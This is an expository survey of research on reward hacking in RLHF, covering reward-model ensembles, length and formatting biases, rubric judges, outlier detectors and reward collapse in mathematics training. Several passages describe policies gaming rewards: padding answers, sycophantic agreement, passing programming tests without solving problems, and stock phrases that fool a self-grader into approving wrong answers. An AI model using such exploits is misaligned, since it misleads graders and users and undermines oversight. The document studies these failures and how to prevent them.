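The full argument, which links these pairs to the training gradient, assumes continuous actions drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, so it applies to text only by analogy. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that their method could favour a region where the proxy is wrong but its scores are flat. An over-extended feature such as length might produce such a region, since each extra word changes the score only slightly. It is unclear whether the 2020 template sat in a flat region or on a narrow peak. Its odd spellings suggest a narrow peak, but the policy could replace "policy" with "behavior" or "attitude" and keep the rest, which suggests that high scores covered a fairly wide area. The proxy rewards of the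 eight summaries and of slightly altered versions would help settle this, but the 2020 paper doesn't give them.

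## Twenty-five reward models and the errors they shared

The eight templated summaries came from a policy optimized against a single reward model, so they can't show whether another reward model would have rewarded the same template. To study this kind of question, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) trained the same reward model many times, starting from different random numbers each time. Errors that recur across the runs come from something all the runs share, such as the data, and the rest are accidents of individual runs.

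### One recipe, 25 results

They built their reward models from T5, a family of Google language models, for three tasks. The first was the Reddit summarization task, and the second was to continue a conversation helpfully. In the third, the policy summarized a news article and the reward model scored the summary's factuality, meaning whether the article supported it.

For each task and each of three model sizes (base, large and XL), they pretrained T5 five times with different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model as a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models. Pretraining used less than one full pass through the data, so models with different pretraining seeds were also trained on different text.

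The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, so ordinary validation gave little reason to prefer one over another. But they often scored different answers highest. When two XL reward models scored 64 summaries of the same post, they gave the same summary the top score 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% of the time if they didn't. The rate expected by chance is 1.6%.

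Eisenstein and colleagues also used one reward model to select the best of n summaries and the others to score the selected summary. The table shows how much higher the selected summary scored than a randomly drawn one, for XL reward models.

| n | Gain by the selecting model's own score | Gain by models with the same pretraining seed | Gain by models with different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
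| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 (90%) | 0.49 (76%) |
| 8 | 1.48 | 1.33 (89%) | 1.13 (76%) |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 (89%) | 1.68 (76%) |

The percentages barely change with n. The last column's percentage also varies by no more than four points at the other sizes and on the helpfulness task. Bell-shaped random error produces this pattern. Up to 64 samples, the errors specific to one reward model account for about the same share of the gain, and quality does not fall.

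If the scores are bell-shaped and equally spread in every model, the percentages also imply that about 76% of the variance in scores is common to all the models, 13% comes from the pretraining seed and 11% from the fine-tuning seed. The common 76% includes any mistake that every model makes, so it isn't all quality.

These proportions needn't hold under reinforcement learning, which moves the policy much further. On the Reddit task, Eisenstein and colleagues drew five summaries per post every 2,000 training steps and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining seeds. They took this as a sign of growing uncertainty about the true reward. The fall could also be partly due to the policy's summaries becoming more alike, which would leave fewer real differences to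 rank.

### A frozen error is not noise

An error is private if it changes with the seed and shared if it doesn't. Private error depends on random numbers, but the developers draw those numbers once, before the policy starts training. After that the reward model is a fixed function that misjudges the same answer by the same amount every time, so its private error doesn't behave like noise.

Suppose an answer's true quality is 1 point, and a judge adds fresh noise, typically about 2 points up or down, each time it grades. A policy that gives this answer 1,000 times will receive an average reward very close to 1, so it can learn the answer's true quality. A frozen reward model that overrates the answer by 2 points scores it 3 all 1,000 times, and training makes the answer more common. Similar answers probably get similar errors, so the policy can move gradually towards the most overrated ones.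 In best-of-n, fresh noise and fixed errors have the same effect, because each answer is scored only once.

Private error can therefore appear as scattered misjudgements, an over-extended feature or an exploit, depending on the seed. Comparing seeds shows where an error came from, but not which of these forms it takes.

### What averaging removes

The obvious defence is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores are averaged or otherwise combined. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each model's error as a shared part c plus a private part u. If these parts are all independent, then for J models

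variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Averaging five reward models cuts the private variance to a fifth and leaves the shared variance unchanged. Given the shares above, using different pretraining seeds would reduce the private part from 24 points to about 5. If all five models shared a pretraining seed, it would fall only to about 15, because averaging would not reduce the 13 points that come from pretraining.

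Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model, T5-XXL, as their main evaluator. When a single XL reward model chose the best summary from 64 candidates, the evaluator scored it above the initial policy's summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of reward models that shared a pretraining seed, and to 90.0% with an ensemble whose models had different pretraining seeds.

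Reinforcement learning separated them further. These are T5-XXL's scores on the helpfulness task for policies trained against base-size reward models:

| Weight of the KL penalty | One reward model | Average of five, same pretraining seed | Average of five, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

As the penalty weakened, the policy trained against one reward model fell 1.78 points from its peak. The policy trained against the more diverse ensemble peaked later and then fell only 0.53 points. Most of the fall in this setting therefore seems to have come from errors that the reward models didn't share. With XL reward models, the policy trained against one reward model fell only from 2.32 to 2.25 at the weakest penalty, and the policies trained against the two ensembles were still improving.

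The T5-XXL evaluator may overrate all of these policies, though, because it was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models and may share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the comparisons, to choose between answers. Ensembles still did better in this evaluation, but it also revealed more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as KL divergence grew.

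Coste and colleagues had been more optimistic two months earlier, reporting that ensembles "practically eliminate" overoptimization under best-of-n. Their five reward models differed only in fine-tuning seed. They got their best results from two cautious rules, which were to take the lowest of the five scores or to subtract a multiple of the scores' variance from their average. The plain average did less well, and still overoptimized when 25% of the labels were flipped. Under PPO, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01 compared with 0.2 for a single reward model.

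The two sets of results may differ because of where the labels came from. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, one gold reward model both labelled the comparisons and did the final grading. If it scored long answers higher, then long answers were better by definition, and a proxy that had learned this preference was not making an error. That set-up leaves little room for shared errors, whereas there is more room when people provide the labels and an outside judge does the checking.

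No rule for combining scores can remove an error that every model makes. Taking the lowest score helps only if at least one model scores the answer correctly. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If five models all give a long answer 5 points, it may deserve 5, or it may deserve 3, with every model overrating it by 2. In both cases the scores are identical and the models don't disagree. Comparing the scores with those of one stronger judge helps, but independent noise in that judge's scores looks exactly like an error that all the other models share.

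### Lists, long summaries and short ones

Eisenstein and colleagues read the answers of policies trained against ensembles, looked for frequent faults, and then tracked each fault during training.

On the Reddit task, the average length of the summaries doubled with the ensemble, and the longest stretch of text shared with the post rose from 28 to 49 characters. The people who made the comparisons had preferred slightly longer summaries, and the data also showed a slight tendency towards copying. The policy took both tendencies far beyond anything in the comparisons. Every member of the ensemble had the same effect on length when used alone, so averaging could not have cancelled it.

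This is the paper's clearest case of an over-extended feature. Length and copying are matters of degree, have some value in moderation, and moved further as training continued. But the plots show averages, so they don't show whether all the summaries doubled in length or some grew far more than others. It's also unclear how much the extra length hurt, because T5-XXL's score for the XL ensemble was still rising at the penalty weight used for these plots (2.37, up from 2.00 at the next weakest penalty).

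On the factuality task, the summaries got shorter instead and increasingly left out numbers. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. For example, one of the articles reports that the footballer Sam Sodje and three of his brothers denied charges of fraudulent trading. The summary "A footballer has appeared in court" would be factual but nearly useless. Ensembles helped only slightly here, probably because every reward model gave high scores to the same simple strategy.

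This last case may not involve an error in the reward model. A vague sentence is unlikely to be false, so the reward model may have scored factuality correctly while the developers wanted more than factuality. More comparisons of the same kind would not fix that mismatch. The case does show that policies don't drift towards length for its own sake. They went in opposite directions on two summarization tasks because the rewards favoured opposite things.

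The helpfulness task is harder to classify. In the comparisons, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training with the ensemble, roughly half of the answers were lists. An over-extended feature would normally have some advantage in the data to begin with, and Eisenstein and colleagues found none. The list format is also a yes-or-no property that recurs across unrelated questions, which makes it look more like an exploit. But a list suits many questions, and nobody measured how much worse the lists made these answers.

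A gradual rise in the average share can't settle the matter either, since it doesn't show whether some questions always received a list or all of them sometimes did.

Only three of the five members favored lists, each pushing the share to about half when used alone, but that was enough to make the ensemble favor them too. If three reward models add a point for a list and two add nothing, the average still adds 0.6 points. Taking the lowest score would have removed this bonus, though Eisenstein and colleagues found that rule worse than averaging overall.

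### Length bias now points both ways

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have tried to train it out of their reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They paired a wrong answer with either a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words) or a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). An unbiased reward model would pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. The oldest of the five did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

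The newer bias also appears in training. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two policies with 8 billion parameters against several rewards. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, average answer length fell by 4% for one policy and 21% for the other. When GPT-5 supplied the reward, length rose by 33% and 37%. GPT-5's ratings of the policies' chat answers also rose, by 2 and 7 points out of 100, but the policies had been trained on GPT-5's judgments, so this is poor evidence that the longer answers were better.

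Whether a reward model counts as biased also depends on which answers are compared. Fein and colleagues found that the same Skywork model, which penalized padding in mathematics, still gave higher scores to longer answers across a broad benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.27. That correlation mixes prompts that need long answers with prompts that don't. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that pooling prompts in this way can mislead. A published correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together. But among answers to the same prompt, the ones best-of-n chooses between, all four of the newer reward models favoured short answers after the correction, and three were more biased than before it.

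### Judges that add up criteria

Policies still tend to write longer answers when a language-model judge grades them against a list of criteria. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), average answer length rose during training from about 1,900 tokens to about 4,900 on legal questions, and from about 2,400 to about 4,900 on financial ones. This happened with every judge tried, under a shared training set-up that had no effective KL penalty. The paper leaves open whether the extra text was useful. *How2Everything* (2026) trained policies to write instructions for everyday procedures. With a term in the reward to control length, two policies matched the length of the reference texts and scored 44 and 49 on the paper's benchmark. In separate runs without that term, the same two models wrote instructions 34% and 53% longer than the reference texts and scored 54 and 67. The paper calls this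 verbosity hacking, although readers may have needed some of the added steps.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined the errors of such judges more closely. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge, and compared each verdict with those of three frontier models. They then measured how often all three rejected a criterion that the training judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, this rate rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

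The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but the mix was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. In about 36% of the mistakes, the answer met only part of a criterion; in 35%, the judge credited something the answer hadn't stated; and in 29%, the answer was merely on a related topic. This looks like gradual exploitation of shared errors rather than a series of new tricks. The categories are broad, though, and judges from different developers might have less in common than these two, which are both OpenAI models.

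Using a better judge also didn't settle what a good answer is. Graders who used the criteria preferred the policy trained with the strong judge, while graders who judged the answers as a whole preferred the original policy. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less concise, less relevant and less accurate. Completeness is a good quality in an answer, but this reward kept increasing with it, without limit.

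Shortening the answers doesn't necessarily repair them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, also from 2026, calls length "the vehicle, not the cause". In its experiments, a variant whose answers were 42% shorter was rated no more appropriate. Fine-tuning a model directly on the dataset's sample answers raised its appropriateness score from 54 to 66, so the data itself did no harm. The damage appeared only when the criteria became a reward that added points for each one met. A policy can earn those points in a short answer too, by packing in items the user doesn't need.

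A length penalty can itself do harm. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, a 3-billion-parameter policy trained against the Skywork model without a penalty kept its original accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. A penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens shortened its answers from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, and the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words. All five reward models tested by Fein and colleagues already preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, so the penalty and the reward model both discouraged hedging.

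### Why formatting errors may be shared

The preference for lists resembles a bias in current judges toward markdown, the notation for headings, bullets and bold type. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared pairs of answers with identical content, one in markdown and the other in plain prose. Four of five language-model judges chose the markdown version in 73% to 97% of the pairs. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average, though this figure is rough because they saw only 30 pairs. The gap is still wide, and it was larger than any effect of length or of the order in which the answers appeared. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate, so the bias isn't inevitable.

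*SteerRM* (2026) offers a possible reason why separately trained reward models share this kind of mistake. It breaks a reward model's internal activity into simpler components, some of which respond to formatting. One became active at the asterisks that mark bold type, whether the text was about a company's staff or a house for sale. Components found in one reward model also worked in others, mostly in the early layers, though the final score depended on them more in some models than in others. If language models generally learn to detect formatting during pretraining, training a reward model with a new seed would change how much a list affects its score but would seldom leave it unable to recognize one.

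## Counting exploiting answers as a separate group

A falling average can mean that a few answers have become much worse or that all of them have become slightly worse. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured how far each answer lay from the initial policy's answers and counted those that lay unusually far away. If a few exploits cause the fall in quality, this count should rise as quality falls, while the other answers stay about as good.

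### From an answer to a distance

An ordinary reward model computes its score from thousands of internal numbers. Miao and colleagues trained one with a bottleneck, which compresses those numbers into 128 or 256 and computes the score from these alone. For each answer, the model produces a mean and a spread for every compressed number, and adds random noise in proportion to the spread. The training penalty for a pair of answers is

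−log P(people's choice) + β × (KL₁ + KL₂)

where KL₁ and KL₂ measure how far the two answers' noisy representations are from a standard bell-shaped distribution, which is the same for every answer. Keeping any detail about an answer makes these terms larger, so training should keep only the details that help predict people's choices.

Miao and colleagues then calculated each answer's squared Mahalanobis distance from the initial policy's answers:

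D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Here s is the answer's compressed representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the initial policy's answers. The formula measures distance in each direction relative to how much the initial policy's answers vary in that direction. If the representation had only two numbers, uncorrelated and with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 among the initial policy's answers, an answer 0.5 above the mean on both would have an ordinary distance of 0.7 but a Mahalanobis distance of 5. Nearly all of the Mahalanobis distance would come from the second number, because it varies so little.

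If the initial policy's answers follow a bell-shaped distribution in every direction, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per compressed number. With 128 numbers, D² averages 128 and exceeds 168 only 1% of the time. Miao and colleagues flagged every answer beyond this 1% threshold and called the flagged fraction the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability.

### The share over training

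Miao and colleagues used four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. They trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, optimized policies against them with PPO, and tested the policies on prompts from 15 datasets. The evidence about ordinary reward models comes from one main policy per language model, so the results on the 15 datasets are not fully independent. However, the same outliers appeared on 15 kinds of prompt, as expected if an exploit spreads across unrelated prompts.

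With an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues tracked this share on three datasets for all four models, and on all 15 datasets for Llama 2. In GPT-4's comparisons of the policies' answers with the initial policy's, quality also fell late in training, and the decline was worst on prompts meant to test harmlessness. Policies trained against the bottleneck reward model kept a low share of outliers, though their quality still declined somewhat on those prompts.

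In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, average quality fell because a growing share of prompts received exploiting answers. The sharp rise in outliers seems to measure that share, but before accepting this, we need to know how the share of outliers would change if exploiting answers did not form a separate group.

### A steady drift can also produce a jump

Suppose training moves every answer's representation by the same amount in the same direction and leaves the spread unchanged. If the shift has a Mahalanobis length of δ, D² follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution with a mean of 128 + δ². The table shows the approximate shares of answers beyond the 1% threshold and beyond a stricter one that only one in 10,000 of the initial policy's answers would exceed.

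| Shift δ | Mean D² | Beyond the 1% threshold | Beyond the 0.01% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 132 | 2% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 144 | 9% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 164 | 40% | 6% |
| 8 | 192 | 86% | 41% |
| 10 | 228 | 99% | 90% |

At a constant rate of drift, the share of outliers would hardly change at first, then rise from 9% to 86% as the shift grew from 4 to 8. A shift of 6, spread evenly over the 128 numbers, moves each one by only about half a standard deviation. A sharp rise in outliers is therefore poor evidence of either a sudden change or a separate group of bad answers.

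The distribution of distances is more informative than the flagged share. If all the answers drift uniformly, their distances form a single hump that moves outwards. At a shift of 6, the flagged 40% are the upper part of that hump, and the stricter threshold would flag only 6%. If instead 40% of the answers exploited the reward model and lay at twice the usual distance, their D² would be about 512, and the stricter threshold would still flag nearly all of them.

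Miao and colleagues' histograms for all 60 combinations of model and dataset suggest that exploiting answers form a separate group. Answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked had much larger distances than the rest, which overlapped with the initial policy's answers. This is the paper's best evidence for the exploit explanation, because a uniform drift would have moved the unlabelled answers too.

But the gap depends a lot on how one measures it. With straight-line distance, the hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily, and with cosine distance nearly everything bunched near zero. In the internal representation of an ordinary reward model, many outliers were not hacked answers. Mahalanobis distance magnifies differences along directions in which the initial policy's answers hardly vary, so the gap means the hacked answers do something the initial policy seldom does, but they may resemble its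 answers in most other ways.

Two processing steps, disclosed in footnotes, also affect the share of outliers. Miao and colleagues applied an extra mapping to the representations, which they say makes hacked answers easier to distinguish. They also discarded the initial policy's most unusual answers so that the distribution of the rest would look more bell-shaped. This can make the reference group look less spread out than it is, and more than 1% of the initial policy's own answers would then count as outliers. Discarding answers should affect the level of the share more than its rise during training.

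A further experiment suggests that these distances matter for quality. Miao and colleagues trained two Llama 2 policies against the bottleneck reward model, one with a penalty on Mahalanobis distance and the other with a KL penalty. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the first policy's answer 57% of the time and the second's 13%, with ties making up the rest. On the harmlessness prompts the gap was much smaller, 30% to 24%. If every move away from the initial policy did equal harm, the KL penalty should have done about as well as the distance penalty on both sets of prompts. The distance penalty directly reduces the share of outliers, so the low share under that penalty is not evidence of anything.

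### What GPT-4 counted as hacked

GPT-4 labeled each answer using only the prompt and the answer, not the distances, so the agreement between its labels and the outliers is informative. Its instructions were to mark an answer as hacked if the answer severely repeated itself, refused an ordinary request out of excessive caution, or strayed extensively from the question. Miao and colleagues show the agreement in plots but don't quantify it, so the number of disagreements is unclear.

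The bigger problem is that the list of three faults is incomplete. A fluent answer with a wrong fact, such as the pothole answer to the 2022 riddle, has none of them and would count as normal. The labels would also miss a slight decline across many answers caused by random error in the reward model. Comparing the quality of the unlabelled answers with that of the initial policy's answers could show whether this happened, but the paper gives win rates only for all the answers to a dataset together. If the unlabelled answers had kept their early gains while the overall win rate fell, the exploit explanation would be much stronger.

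The listed faults also occur without optimization. When someone asked about keeping a chinchilla, the initial policy described the animal, reached a conclusion, and then started again from its first sentence. This answer could count as hacked under the instructions given to GPT-4, although no reward model had influenced it.

### Reading the answers

In the paper, questions about chinchillas, imported cars and feeding wild deer all received nearly the same apology and refusal, which is plainly an exploit. Other hacked answers are harder to classify. When asked about the right soil for a cactus, the policy covered drainage, nutrients and acidity, and wished the reader "happy and healthy plants". It then recommended bringing the plant indoors and immediately explained how to move it outside. An answer about odd Christmas traditions named a few and then added a long series of good wishes.

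Both of these give a usable answer but continue after they should have stopped. That could be a preference for length taken too far, although the good wishes recur and might earn a reward of their own. GPT-4's labels group such answers with the refusals. So an outlier may be either an exploit or a useful feature pushed too far, and the share of outliers doesn't distinguish between them.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, read answers from policies that they had trained with PPO and the raw reward. They found three recurring patterns:

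- **High-reward phrases in incoherent text.** A user wanted slides about chip design in aerospace and defence. The policy wrote of "adaptive aeronautical nebulae" and "celestial gardens", with hardly any meaning.
- **Excessive length.** The policy wrote far more than the user needed.
- **On-topic answers that miss the request.** A user asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compares with a trip to Las Vegas. The policy praised the beaches, spas and golf at length but gave no prices.

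The Caribbean answer is also too long, so the patterns overlap. Fu and colleagues don't report how often each occurred. The aerospace answer is the clearer exploit. Its odd vocabulary comes partly from the prompt, so the same trick would probably use different words on a medical question. A search for repeated phrases works well on the 2020 summaries but could miss this trick.

The patterns only partly match the faults on GPT-4's list. Fu and colleagues did not list excessive caution, and GPT-4's instructions did not mention incoherent jargon, though GPT-4 might have marked it as straying from the question. Reward models evidently differ in what they overrate, so a labeller with a fixed list will work better on some policies than on others.

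In one of these runs, exploitation had spread beyond a minority of answers. After a single pass through its training prompts, a policy with 2 billion parameters gave answers more than twice as long as the initial policy's, and a language-model judge preferred them only 0.4% of the time. Nearly every answer had become worse, so we can't tell from a snapshot at this point whether they deteriorated together or one group at a time.

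Length was not the only cause. Fu and colleagues also tried a reward model designed to separate length from quality, and used only its quality score. The resulting answers were longer still, about four times the length of the initial policy's, and won no comparisons.

The errors were concentrated among high scores. Fu and colleagues converted each proxy reward into the probability that the reward model would prefer the answer to one from the initial policy. This probability roughly tracked the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, where the answer's proxy reward is 1.4 points higher than the initial policy's, and became unreliable above that. They then used the probability as the reward. Raising the lead from 0 to 1.4 points adds 0.3 to this reward, but raising it from 1.4 to 5 adds only 0.19. After one pass through the training prompts, the judge preferred the new policy's answers about 71%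 of the time, after adjusting for length.

We would expect this if a few exploits earned very high scores, since the change removes most of their advantage without anyone having to identify them. But it would also help against heavy-tailed random error. Part of the benefit may have nothing to do with reward errors, because large rewards also destabilized the separate network that PPO uses to predict future reward. The change made less difference under an algorithm without such a network.

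### Breaking the reward into features

To show that a few patterns cause the fall, researchers would need to know how much of the excess reward each pattern earns. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, come closest to measuring this. Their method doesn't need the original reward model. If training tilts the initial policy towards high-reward answers, the reward determines how much more probable each answer becomes. They therefore trained a network to pick out the optimized policy's answer from a set of five, with the other four from the initial policy. If the network gives answer i a score of Rᵢ, its probability of choosing that answer is

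exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)

The tilt's rescaling constant is the same for all five answers, so it cancels. In tests with known reward models, the reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the original ones.

Beigi and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature adds to or subtracts from the score separately. The researchers collected examples of a known kind of hacking and selected the features whose average contribution to those examples' scores was at least two standard deviations above normal.

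For length bias, the method selected 22 such features in four families: wordy elaboration (8 features), restatement (6), needless caveats (5) and padding with lists (3). For excessive caution, it selected 19 features in three families. These numbers are small, and the selected features unsurprisingly describe the fault in question, because the method starts from examples that all have one known fault. Still, the features identified hacked answers better than simpler measures did. In the length experiment, they ranked a hacked answer above a normal one 88% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple heuristic and 68% for the proxy reward.

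The family counts don't measure how much reward each family earns. A synthetic experiment with a gold reward gives a rough idea of the total. After ordinary PPO, the proxy reward exceeded the gold reward by 1.86 points. Further training with the suspect features removed from the reward cut this gap to 0.62. Penalizing the features cut it to 0.41 and raised the gold reward from 3.52 to 4.38. A stronger KL penalty left a gap of 1.42. The suspect features seem to account for much of the excess, although the extra training may have changed other things too. Beigi and colleagues describe the families only for length and caution, so a count of patterns in this experiment is still missing.

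### Detectors and the top of the ranking

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* describes a detector trained on the internal representations of ordinary reward models. Among answers with similarly high proxy rewards, the detector gave exploiting answers an average probability of 0.21 of being genuine, and genuine answers 0.89. Miao and colleagues had found no reliable separation in an ordinary reward model's representation, but they measured only distance. A trained detector can learn which directions matter, so the bottleneck may be necessary only for methods without labelled examples. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave the same two groups averages of 0.34 and 0.78, which suggests that its labels are useful but separate the groups less clearly than the detector's.

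The study covers three known exploits, each in a separate task. Among the plotted answers with the highest proxy rewards, 74 of 106 agreed with a user who was wrong, 109 of 119 were padded, and 303 of 305 passed programming tests without solving the problem. When a task has an effective exploit, as these do, exploiting answers can make up most of those with the highest proxy rewards.

During training, a growing group of answers moved into the region of high reward and probable exploitation, while the rest did not. This group reached 26% of answers for agreement, 40% for padding and 42% for programming. The pattern is much closer to a mixture of two groups than to a uniform drift. However, the detector determines where the boundary between the groups falls, and GPT-4 classified more of the programming answers (57%) as exploiting the tests.

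True performance changed differently in each task. In the agreement task, it rose with the proxy reward for a long time before the two diverged. In the padding task, it peaked early and then declined, much as in the 2022 curves. In the programming task, the paper describes a sudden collapse to below the initial policy's level, but its results table shows PPO solving 37% of problems on unseen tests, against 32% for the initial policy. In all three tasks, a judge still preferred the optimized policy's answers to the initial policy's more than half the time.

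## Sudden collapse into repetition

The sharpest falls in quality occur when training on mathematics problems, where a reward model gives the score and a program can check the final answers. Accuracy can collapse within a few dozen training steps, and in one run it collapsed in five. The policy's answers usually hint at why.

### Reward for every line

A step-level reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the answer as a whole. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model against three of them. PRM scores whether each step is correct, PQM learns to rank a solution's steps against each other, and CRM is the conditional reward model the paper introduces. None of these runs rewarded the policy for a correct final answer.

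With PRM and PQM, the reward rose sharply while accuracy on MATH500 collapsed early in training. The answers became extremely long and repetitive. With CRM, the policy kept improving and reached 77.8%, slightly above the 76.2% of a policy rewarded only for correct final answers.

The scores in the paper's results table are probably from policies saved before they collapsed. The table lists 71.6% for PRM and 72.0% for PQM, close to the 71.8% that Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) measured in *Stop Summation* for the same model before any training.

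Zhang and colleagues print two of the repetitive answers. One problem is to find the sum of the first nine terms of an arithmetic sequence whose fourth and sixth terms add up to 18. The policy finds that the fifth term is 9 and only has to calculate 9 × 9 = 81, but it writes "9 · 99", starts again, repeats a heading about the first nine terms, and ends in fragments such as "Let" and "Let9". The other problem is about how many residents of a town own various objects. The policy restates the numbers and then repeatedly writes an instruction to find the maximum and minimum of an unrelated function.

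The repeated lines in the two answers have no phrase in common, so a search for stock phrases would have found nothing. Zhang and colleagues measured the repetition itself. They strip out formulas and code, then calculate

repetition-n = 1 − (different n-word sequences) / (all n-word sequences)

The repeat score is the larger of the values for n = 2 and n = 3. A sentence of six different words scores 0. The same sentence scores 0.45 when written twice, 0.90 when written ten times, and 0.99 when written 100 times.

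The score is an imperfect measure of repetition. Pairs such as "of the" recur in any long text, so even good answers score higher as they get longer. It also counts repetition only within a single answer, so each of the templated summaries from 2020 would score close to 0. But under PRM and PQM the average score came close to its maximum of 1, so most individual answers must have scored high. Even an average of 0.9 would require at least 80% of them to score above 0.5. An average of true quality has no such maximum, so we can't infer from it what most answers look like.

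Repetition raises the total reward under PRM because training adds up the scores of the steps, any text between blank lines counts as a step, and PRM's scores are positive. If each harmless line scores 0.9, a ten-line solution scores 9 and 500 copies of one line score 450. CRM instead estimates h, the chance that a solution goes wrong at a step if it was right until then, and gives a reward of log(1 − h). These rewards are never positive, and they add up to the logarithm of the probability that the whole solution is correct. A line with a 1% chance of error lowers the total by about 0.01, so 500 such lines lower it by about 5.

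This arithmetic doesn't explain every result. Zhang and colleagues also tried taking the logarithm of PRM's and PQM's scores, and removing it from CRM's. All three variants failed, but their answers got shorter instead of longer. That makes sense for PRM and PQM, where every line now reduced the total reward. But with the logarithm removed from CRM, every line added to the total, so its answers should have grown longer.

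The best-of-n results fit the arithmetic better. Zhang and colleagues scored each of these answers by its worst step, so repetition could not raise the score. Between 8 and 128 samples, accuracy on MATH500 with PRM and PQM never fell by more than 3 points, and it rose by 4 points when a weaker model wrote the answers. The initial policy may also have produced very few loops to choose from.

### The same scores, added up differently

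Cheng and colleagues directly tested the effect of summing the step scores. They kept the same step-level reward model and changed only whether the policy's reward was their sum or approximately the lowest one. In some runs, they also gave the policy a point for each correct final answer on a tenth of the problems.

| How the step scores count | Step scores only | With known answers for 10% of problems |
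|---|---|---|
| Sum | Collapse at training step 25 | Collapse at training step 25 |
| Lowest score | Collapse at training step 270 | Stable |

By training step 80, the policies trained on sums averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model. The best policy trained on the lowest score alone reached 49.3%, and adding known answers raised this to 53.3%.

When the reward was the sum of the step scores, the policy learned to plan without solving. Its response to one trigonometry problem has seven headed steps about which identities to use and no calculation. When the reward was the lowest step score, the policy eventually wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The reward model scores each step without access to later ones, so its score for a pleasantry could not reflect that nothing followed. Replacing the sum with the lowest score delayed the collapse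 more than tenfold, but it led to another exploit and the collapse was still sudden.

### Collapse under self-grading

A policy can also learn to exploit its own grading. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model solve school mathematics problems and then grade its own solutions. The grading prompt asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when they trained on known answers. When they kept training far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward continued to rise.

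When Rentschler and Roberts read the late solutions, they found formulaic reasoning that had little to do with the problem. Some solutions included the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and others repeated the final answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts compare this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever they read. They don't report how many solutions used each trick.

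Averaging the verdicts of four graders, three of them frozen models from other developers, made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The policy found templates that most of the graders accepted. This is further evidence that separately trained models can share errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues found for reward models.

Giving the grader a few known answers worked much better. On 10% of the prompts, Rentschler and Roberts showed the grader the right answer before asking the question, and accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. The policy had no way to distinguish these prompts from the others, so it couldn't limit its genuine attempts to them.

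The logarithm may explain why so few known answers were enough. Suppose stock phrases raise the probability of "Yes" from 80% to 99% on ordinary prompts, a gain of 0.21 in log probability. On prompts where the grader has the right answer, the probability falls from 99% to 0.1% if the policy has stopped solving problems, a loss of 6.9. Cheating then loses reward overall if the grader has the answer on more than 3% of prompts. If the reward were the probability itself, the figure would be 16%. The same reasoning suggests why summed scores still failed for Cheng and colleagues with known answers for 10% of problems. A correct final answer earned one point, while the sum could grow with every extra step.

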